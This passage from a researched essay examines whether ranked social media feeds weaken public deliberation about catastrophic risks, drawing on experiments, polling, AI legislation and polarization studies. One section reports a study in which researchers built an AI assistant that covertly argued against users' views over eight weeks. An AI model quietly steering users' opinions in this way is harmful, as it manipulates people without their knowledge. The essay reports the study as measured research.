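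*Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026), a simulation study, compares a newest-first feed with one that puts the most reshared messages on top. It predicts that new messages will quickly displace old ones in the newest-first feed, regardless of quality, while messages that succeed early will stay near the top of the popularity feed. If real feeds work this way, ranking would draw attention towards dangers that are already famous and away from those few people have heard of. But real ranked feeds can combine popularity with recency, as X's does by filtering out old posts.

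Castaldo, Frasca and Venturini (2022) explain in *On Online Attention Dynamics* that progress on this question has been slow because researchers need data that cover a whole media audience and also record individual choices. *Social Physics* (2026), a manifesto for the field, still lists the link between attention and information quality as a task for future research.

Faster turnover does not necessarily harm deliberation about slow risks. Concern about a subject can last for years even if a hashtag about it disappears in 12 hours, and climate change returns to the news with every summit. Falkenberg and colleagues found that Twitter activity about the summits closely followed Google searches, with peaks for the two summits that produced major agreements. This suggests that events determined when people paid attention, both on and off the platform.

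The acceleration was also negligible for Wikipedia traffic and scientific citations. Specialists may therefore keep studying a danger at their usual pace while the public turns to other topics. Their work may be enough to deal with an asteroid, but emissions cuts also need voters' support through several elections.

### Headlines about AI catastrophe

People disagree about which dangers of AI deserve attention. Some critics argue that stories about AI escaping human control distract the public from present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024.

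Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

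The table shows the estimated effects of the existential headlines. The third study repeated the main measures from the first two with a larger sample. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Scale | First test | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
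| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 result supports the distraction theory, but it narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the third study. If anything, reading about catastrophe made people slightly more worried about AI in general. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

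The experiments are good evidence that existential headlines don't make people care less about other harms, at least right after reading them. But a feed could still distract people from those harms because its space is limited. If a ranked feed shows someone ten stories about AI in a week and eight concern extinction, they will learn little about biased hiring software, even if they would care about it just as much. Hoes and Gilardi did not test this effect, because they gave people extra headlines without making topics compete for space.

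Politicians and funders could also be distracted even if voters are not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions the causal steps in the distraction argument. For example, talk of extinction and investment in AI grew together, but the release of ChatGPT could explain both. The analysis accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could divert attention from present harms.

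None of this measures accuracy. A quiz can test whether someone knows how Covid-19 spreads, but it can't test whether their estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe is right, because nobody knows the answer. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%, but that is also an opinion. Researchers could instead quiz people on established facts, such as what an AI system did in a particular incident or what the law requires of its developer.

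To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would also need to compare posts about AI in ranked and chronological feeds, then test whether the difference changes what people know or worry about. The headline experiments show that such a test is possible, since five headlines shifted ratings by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They don't show whether X, YouTube or TikTok favors alarming posts about AI, reassuring ones or neither.

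### Public decisions about AI in late 2026

By late 2026, AI had become a subject of legislation, local votes and diplomacy. Committees in the US House of Representatives passed 11 AI bills over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached a vote of the full chamber (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had no timetable either (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Among senators, the Republican John Kennedy wanted a way to shut AI systems down, the independent Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and the Republican Josh Hawley had a safety bill.

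By December 4, the proposals had become more ambitious. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

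So far, AI does not divide the parties as climate change does. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported in September that senators from both parties were preparing a bill together, and the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. In a September letter published by the advocacy organization ARI (2026), groups ranging from the conservative Institute for Family Studies to the progressive Demand Progress Action asked the Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits.

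Voters have mostly encountered AI through data centers. Ten states had a total of 41 local measures to restrict data centers on the ballot on November 3, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters sided against data centers in all but one measure. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five of its towns, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centers outright, and four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts.

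In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers. Donald Trump won about 55% of the state's vote in 2024, so many of the ban's supporters must not have voted for the Democrats. Democratic candidates still campaigned on the issue more in some states. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that James Talarico, the party's winning Senate candidate in Texas, campaigned to end a tax exemption for data centers. If the issue becomes closely associated with one party, the backlash that Merkley and Stecula describe for climate change could happen again.

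On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes him as saying that governments too often "are playing catch-up". The US government had taken a different approach in September, when Trump and several technology executives reached an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes.

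### Busy debates and slow laws

All this activity shows that AI has people's attention, but attention is only one part of deliberative capacity. The data center votes, for example, were mainly about concerns other than catastrophic risk. Trapnell lists water and electricity use, noise, land and strain on the power grid among voters' worries, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasizes utility costs and pollution. Those are good reasons for a town to refuse a data center, but the company may build it in the next county instead, which would not affect the safety of its models.

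The lopsided results are also weak evidence of how carefully people thought. Opponents are more likely to seek a vote in towns where they expect to win, so the 41 places may not be typical. Even a unanimous vote could be based on a false claim about water use. To judge the quality of the debate, researchers would need to know whether voters had the facts roughly right, had heard the arguments about jobs and tax revenue, and would have changed their minds if the facts had been different.

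The same caution applies to Congress and the UN. The three bills may have similar structures because legislators increasingly agree about what works, or because they borrowed from each other under pressure to act. Guterres was a few weeks from leaving office when he made a request that no country is obliged to meet.

Slow lawmaking is weak evidence that feeds have damaged public debate. In the United States, a bill must pass both chambers of Congress and usually needs the president's approval, and companies with a lot to lose can lobby at every stage. Congress was slow to act on climate change before ranked feeds existed. The European Union, where people use the same platforms, adopted its AI Act in 2024, so ranked feeds don't make legislation impossible, though they could still slow it.

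A count of laws can also leave out decisions that governments make in other ways. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. A White House body called the SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Some delay may have improved the legislation, if lawmakers used the autumn to learn from the summer's AI incidents.

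Researchers could look for harm from feeds more directly by following members of Congress who sponsor bills with the other party. If ranking discourages cooperation, those members should receive many hostile posts after they announce a joint bill, ranked feeds should show those posts to more of their voters than chronological feeds do, and the members who receive the most should be more likely to withdraw from the bill. If members withdraw just as often when few voters see the attacks, lobbying or pressure from party leaders would be a better explanation.

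## Whether the measured effects add up to a weaker response

In experiments, switching on X's ranked feed moved political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations (SD), and new ranking rules on three platforms reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. Neither change is large for one person. The importance of such changes for a country depends on how many people use the feed and how closely contested the country's decisions are.

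### From one person's attitude to national opinion

If attitudes follow a bell curve, half of a platform's users start above the midpoint. Moving everyone up by 0.12 SD puts 54.8% of them above it, and moving everyone up by 0.027 SD puts 51.1% above it. Suppose that one adult in five uses the feed and nobody else changes. National opinion then moves by a fifth as much:

- Larger shift: 0.2 × 4.8 points ≈ 1.0 point
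- Smaller shift: 0.2 × 1.1 points ≈ 0.2 points

The same shift has less effect on the total when few people hold a view to begin with.

| Users who hold the view at first | After a 0.12 SD shift | National change | After a 0.027 SD shift | National change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.8% | 1.0 points | 51.1% | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 23.5% | 0.7 points | 20.8% | 0.2 points |
| 5% | 6.4% | 0.3 points | 5.3% | 0.1 points |

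In the bottom row, the larger shift barely changes national opinion, but it increases the share of users who hold the view by over a quarter. That could matter if, for example, the view is that threatening health officials is acceptable, because a small group can do harm without majority support.

An audience of one in five is realistic for some platforms. HispanicAd's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet*, which reprints survey figures from August 2025, reports that 20% of American adults regularly get news on Instagram and the same share do on TikTok. For X the figure is 12%, which would lower the larger estimate from 1.0 to 0.6 points.

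The 1.0 figure may be too high for other reasons. The 0.12 SD shift occurred among people who had chosen the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample. If only people like them react this way, the national change is about 0.2 points (0.2 × 0.24 × 4.8). Gauthier and colleagues found that the effect was no different among people whose age, education and other recorded traits made them likely to choose that feed, which is some evidence that other people react similarly. But they studied only people who used X at least several times a month, and they expect smaller effects among occasional users. They also warn that the results depend on who owns the platform and on the period studied.

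The two figures also measure different things. The larger one measures a shift toward conservative positions, which is not the same as a loss of judgment. The smaller one measures how much new rules reduced polarization, rather than how much the usual ranking caused.

### When a point matters

A small shift in opinion usually doesn't change the result of a vote. When 71% of Ohioans favor a temporary ban on new data centers, losing a point makes no difference. But if a measure needs 50% to pass and its support is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a shift of 1.0 point would reverse the result in 5% of votes, and a shift of 0.2 points in 1%. Those odds are worrying if the vote concerns pandemic preparation, although the shift could also rescue a good measure. They apply only to close contests, and only if the feed moves opinion on the question people are voting on.

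Vaccination is different because every additional refusal adds some risk. Neither experiment measured willingness to get vaccinated, but suppose that a feed reduced it by 0.12 SD. If 20% of users would have refused a vaccine before, 23.5% would refuse it now. If one adult in five uses the feed, the national refusal rate would rise by 0.7 percentage points, or about 1.8 million people in a country with 260 million adults. The smaller shift would add about 400,000 refusals.

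Vaccination also has a threshold above which outbreaks die out. If each case would infect five people in a population without immunity, and the vaccine always prevents infection, the threshold is 80% (1 − 1/5). At that level, each case infects one other person on average. At 79.3%, each case infects 1.035 others, so the outbreak takes about 20 rounds of infection to double. A country that falls just below the threshold therefore doesn't face a sudden disaster, unless the refusals are concentrated in a few towns where coverage drops much further.

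Seger argues that societies need more epistemic security than they used to. If that is right, more countries would be close to the level they need, so small losses would matter more often.

### Effects on people outside the experiment

Both estimates assume that people don't influence one another. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changes its ranking for everyone. In related experiments, people who had become less polarized then liked and shared posts that were less polarizing, which would improve their friends' feeds. People who write posts might also adapt to the new ranking.

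A simple model shows how strong this influence would have to be. Suppose that every point of change in one group causes a further k points in the people they influence, who pass on the same fraction in turn. The total is then:

total change = direct change ÷ (1 − k)

If k is 0.3, the total is 1.4 times the direct change, so 0.2 points become about 0.3. Turning 0.2 points into 2 would require k to be 0.9, meaning people pass on nearly all of the change. Stray and colleagues say their design cannot estimate such indirect effects. k could also be negative if people react against the change, which would shrink the total. Falkenberg and colleagues suspect that climate activism provoked this kind of backlash among skeptics.

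### Whether slow exposure builds up

Critics often object that an experiment lasting a few months cannot measure the effect of ten years on a platform. Whether the years add up depends on how quickly each effect fades. If a feed has the same effect every week, the total eventually levels off:

long-run effect = weekly effect ÷ (1 − share that survives each week)

If half the effect carries over from one week to the next, the total never exceeds twice one week's effect. If 99% carries over, the total can approach 100 times one week's effect, though that takes years.

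The best recent test of slow exposure used a chatbot instead of a feed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026) built an AI assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions for eight more weeks. One version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever this fit naturally into a conversation. Other participants used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

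Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the change was 1 percentage point for covert persuasion and 21 for the conversation. The 1-point estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and showed no sign of one growing over time.

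Much of the gap arose because the assistant rarely had an opening to raise the subject. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, 40% of the people assigned to covert persuasion never encountered it. The arguments also had little effect on the people who did receive them, an estimated 0.068 SD. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third but were no more persuaded.

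There are also signs that the effects fade. The covert effect was 0.099 SD among people who had an opening to discuss basic income within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one within a week. These groups depended on what people chose to talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive. A side experiment gives better evidence. Participants who were paid to discuss social media with a chatbot that favored it moved 0.168 SD toward the chatbot's view, and 0.101 SD of that shift remained three weeks later. If fading continued at the same rate, about 84% of the effect would remain after each week. Repeated exposure could then build up to roughly six times one week's effect, but most of that increase would come within four months, and the effect would then level off rather than grow steadily for decades.

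The comparison with feeds has several limits:

- A chatbot mostly waits for a subject to come up, whereas a feed can show someone political posts every day. The experiment tested rare exposure much better than heavy exposure.
- The chatbot argued against people's existing views. A ranked feed often shows people posts they already agree with, along with the likes and replies of others, and it can lead them to follow new accounts.
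- Basic income is not a subject that most Americans associate with a party. Velez and colleagues expect still smaller effects on more polarized issues, but hostility toward the other party may respond to different things than policy views do.
- The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward, before it had time to fade, so the contrast between 1 and 21 points somewhat exaggerates the advantage of open persuasion.

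By the bell-curve arithmetic, a shift of 0.36 SD should move about 14% of people across the midpoint, but the experiment found a change of 21 percentage points. The two figures need not match exactly, because the 21 points come from one question and the 0.36 SD from an average of three, but the difference is a reason to treat the national estimates as approximate.

Research on reducing polarization also suggests that effects don't build up easily. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combined the results of 77 treatments, such as correcting people's mistaken ideas about the other party, and found that their effects faded within two weeks. Two further experiments tested giving people several treatments in one sitting and giving them repeated "booster shots", but neither approach produced a much larger or longer-lasting change. Stray and colleagues also suspect they had already measured most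 of the long-run effect on individual users, because people generally finish adjusting to a platform change in about three months.

The X experiment points the other way, since the effects of X's ranking may persist after people have spent seven weeks without it. However, opinions about a current event may stop mattering once the event is over, even if people still hold them. To find out whether the effects build up, researchers would have to keep people on different feeds for years and survey them regularly.

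### Journalists and officials as a shortcut

A feed could influence a country without changing most people's minds if it changes what journalists cover or what officials believe the public wants. Pew Research Center found in 2022 that 94% of American journalists used social media for their jobs. They used Twitter most often, while the public most often got news from Facebook. In Britain, 70% of journalists always or often used social media to find stories, sources or opinions, and 5% never did, according to the Reuters Institute's *The use of social media and audience analytics by UK journalists* (2025).

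More recent surveys suggest that this dependence is weakening. PR Newswire's *Quick Takeaways from the 2026 State of the Media Report* (2026) reports that 37% of journalists regularly use X for work, compared with 62% for LinkedIn. Matter's *Examining Muck Rack’s “State of Journalism in 2026” Report* reports that 21% of journalists surveyed by the media software company Muck Rack considered social media very important to producing their work, down from 33% in 2024. According to MediaPost, the Muck Rack survey covered 897 journalists, mostly in the United States, and 86% said that pitches from public relations staff inspired at least some of their stories.

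Still, 37% is about three times the share of American adults who regularly get news on X, though the ratio is rough because the two surveys asked different questions of different groups. What happens on X could reach many people who never open it. For example, a story that starts there and then runs on television reaches viewers who use no ranked feed.

Reporters can use a platform without relying much on its ranked feed, for example by searching for eyewitnesses or checking a list of trusted scientists. Researchers could test the ranking's influence by randomly assigning reporters to ranked or chronological feeds and comparing the stories they pitch.

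Hostility could also discourage journalists from covering contested subjects such as vaccine safety. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 19% of British journalists who regularly promoted their work on social media often received demeaning or hateful speech, compared with 9% of those who promoted it occasionally. But the survey does not establish that promoting their work caused the abuse, and journalists who cover contested subjects may also promote their work more.

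Evidence about officials is more anecdotal. European parties told Facebook that its ranking rewarded attacks on opponents, and Falkenberg and colleagues describe politicians as heavy users of Twitter, but neither observation shows that a feed changed an official's decision. If feeds do change such decisions, adding up their effects on national opinion would be a poor guide to society's response, because in a committee that divides 11 to 10, one legislator who drops a bill after a week of online attacks matters more than a one-point shift in public opinion.

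The political scientist Sean Westwood argues in Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) that efforts to change individuals cannot succeed while political and media systems "reward outrage with votes and viewership". Stray and colleagues accept much of that argument but count ranking as part of the system, because a new ranking rule would change what users see and also what politicians and journalists are rewarded for. Westwood's argument therefore weakens the case for relying on quizzes and conversations more than the case for changing feeds.

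### Tipping points

Small effects can also have large consequences when people's choices depend on one another. In a 1978 example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, 100 people each join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. The first person needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, each new participant brings in another, and everyone joins. If the second person needed two others instead of one, the riot would stop at one person.

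Mask-wearing early in an epidemic could spread in a similar way. A slight increase in reluctance might then stop the habit from spreading, which would be hard to predict from the average change in attitudes. Experiments that change only a few people's feeds would probably miss the effect too.

But this only works when people's thresholds are very finely spaced. If most people will wear a mask once a tenth of their neighbors do, making one person more reluctant doesn't change the outcome. A small push in the other direction could also start a good habit. Tipping points therefore widen the range of possible outcomes, but they aren't evidence that ranking makes the average outcome worse. Critics who cite them against a particular feed would need evidence that a society was close to a tipping point and that the feed was pushing it the wrong way.

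### What could make the effect smaller or reverse it

Other media may reduce or cancel a feed's effects. Someone who sees a misleading vaccine post may hear a doctor correct it on the radio that evening. This protection could weaken as more people use social media for news. *More people get their news from social media than anywhere else* (2026) quotes the latest Digital News Report, in which 54% of people across 48 markets got news from social media and video networks. For the first time, these were on average more popular than television or news organizations' own sites and apps. Other media can also add to the harm, as some cable news programs did during Covid-19.

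Faster warnings could outweigh a small loss of trust. Suppose a ranked feed brings a true report of an outbreak to officials six days sooner than a chronological feed would, and cases double every three days. If officials act at once, they face a quarter as many cases. That could save more lives than would be lost to a 0.7-point rise in vaccine refusal. But the early warning from Wuhan is not evidence of this benefit, because nothing shows that a ranked feed sped it up.

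Ranking might also widen participation. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on ranking raised engagement with X by 0.14 SD, and people who left Facebook in 2020 took part in politics less, with the decline mostly in online activity. More participation can bring in people whom officials usually overlook, such as patients who notice a side effect before doctors do. It can also increase the influence of people who already post the most. None of the ranking experiments measured whether officials received better information.

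### Whether hostility between parties harms government

Even a large effect on affective polarization would matter little for catastrophic risks if people's feelings about the other party did not affect how a country is governed. In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) argue that these feelings have little influence on political choices because voters consider more relevant things, such as the economy or a candidate's positions.

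In four of the five experiments by Broockman and colleagues, participants played a game with someone who seemed to belong to the other party. That person received some money, and any part of it they sent to the participant would triple in value. In one version the other player sent a large share, and in the other nothing, apparently because of the participant's party. The fifth experiment used different methods, including correcting false beliefs about the other party. Broockman and colleagues estimate that the experiments, which included 12,341 people, reversed the equivalent of three decades of growth in affective polarization.

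People felt more comfortable dealing with the other party, but they did not change their support for democratic norms or bipartisanship, their judgments of their representatives' votes, or their estimates of unemployment and Covid-19 deaths. The Covid-19 result suggests that disliking the other party less does not by itself make people's beliefs about a danger more accurate. If undoing three decades of polarization has no measurable effect on these outcomes, undoing two and a half years of it, the effect Stray and colleagues report, should not have one either, at least right away.

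In *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not improve anti-democratic attitudes* (2023), Chu, Stagnaro and colleagues tested other treatments on 8,385 people. According to Scientific American, the treatments, which included thinking about a friend from the other party, reduced polarization but not antidemocratic attitudes.

*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024), by Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, compared the treatments among 32,059 Americans. Twenty-three reduced hostility toward the other party, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices and five reduced support for partisan violence. However, the treatments that reduced hostility also tended to reduce biased judgments of political facts, support for undemocratic candidates and opposition to bipartisan cooperation.

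Cooperation and accurate judgment matter more directly for catastrophic risks than most of the democratic norms in these studies, and on both, Voelkel and colleagues' results conflict with those of Broockman and colleagues. This may be partly because Broockman and colleagues asked people to react to the voting records of real members of Congress, whereas Voelkel and colleagues used more general attitude scales. A treatment such as a sympathetic story about an opponent might also improve several attitudes at once without the drop in hostility causing the other improvements. Opposition to bipartisan cooperation was also low to begin with. People who received no treatment averaged 20.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with 68.1 for hostility toward the other party. If Congress fails to cooperate, voters' opposition is therefore unlikely to be the main reason.

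Most of this evidence is American, and it may not apply elsewhere. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment in which researchers asked people in nine democracies to list at least three things they had in common with supporters of the party they liked least. Where the exercise worked, it warmed their feelings toward those supporters by 3 to 10 points. Overall, people became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of democratic rights. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, concludes that too much polarization is dangerous. Berntzen also reports that people became more willing to compromise, but across the nine countries that change was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes. In the United States the exercise had no clear effect, and in Italy several attitudes became worse.

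Berntzen suggests that American polarization may now be too entrenched for a brief exercise to reveal its harm. That is possible, but Broockman and colleagues made Americans much less hostile and still saw no political effects. If there is lasting harm, a better explanation may be that hostility affects government slowly, for instance by changing which candidates run for office. Broockman and colleagues measured only immediate effects. They did not test whether these effects accumulate or whether hostility lowers trust in government.

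### How strong each link is

In the table, "strong" means studies with different designs agree, "moderate" means at least one good experiment or several consistent comparisons, and "weak" means mostly anecdotes, models or indirect evidence.

| Link | Strength of evidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking → hostile posts in the feed | Strong for X, moderate for Facebook | More hostile posts |
| Ranking → posts from low-credibility sources | Moderate for Facebook, weak for X | Fewer on Facebook in 2020; mixed on X |
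| Ranking → attention to catastrophic risks | Weak | Unknown |
| Ranking → political opinions | Moderate | More conservative on X in 2023; no measurable change on Facebook or Instagram in 2020 |
| Hostile posts → affective polarization | Moderate | Slightly more polarization |
| Ranking → accuracy of beliefs | Moderate over months, weak over years | No measurable change over months; unknown over years |
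| Ranking → trust in institutions | Moderate over months, weak over years | No measurable change over months; unknown over years |
| Effects on users → posters, journalists and officials | Weak | Probably more harm, of unknown size |
| Affective polarization → less cooperation and weaker democratic norms | Moderate but conflicting | Little or no effect in most US experiments; some harm in other countries |
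| Low trust and partisan differences → worse pandemic response | Moderate, mostly from correlations | More infections and deaths |
| Ranking → a country's response to a catastrophe | No direct evidence | Unknown |
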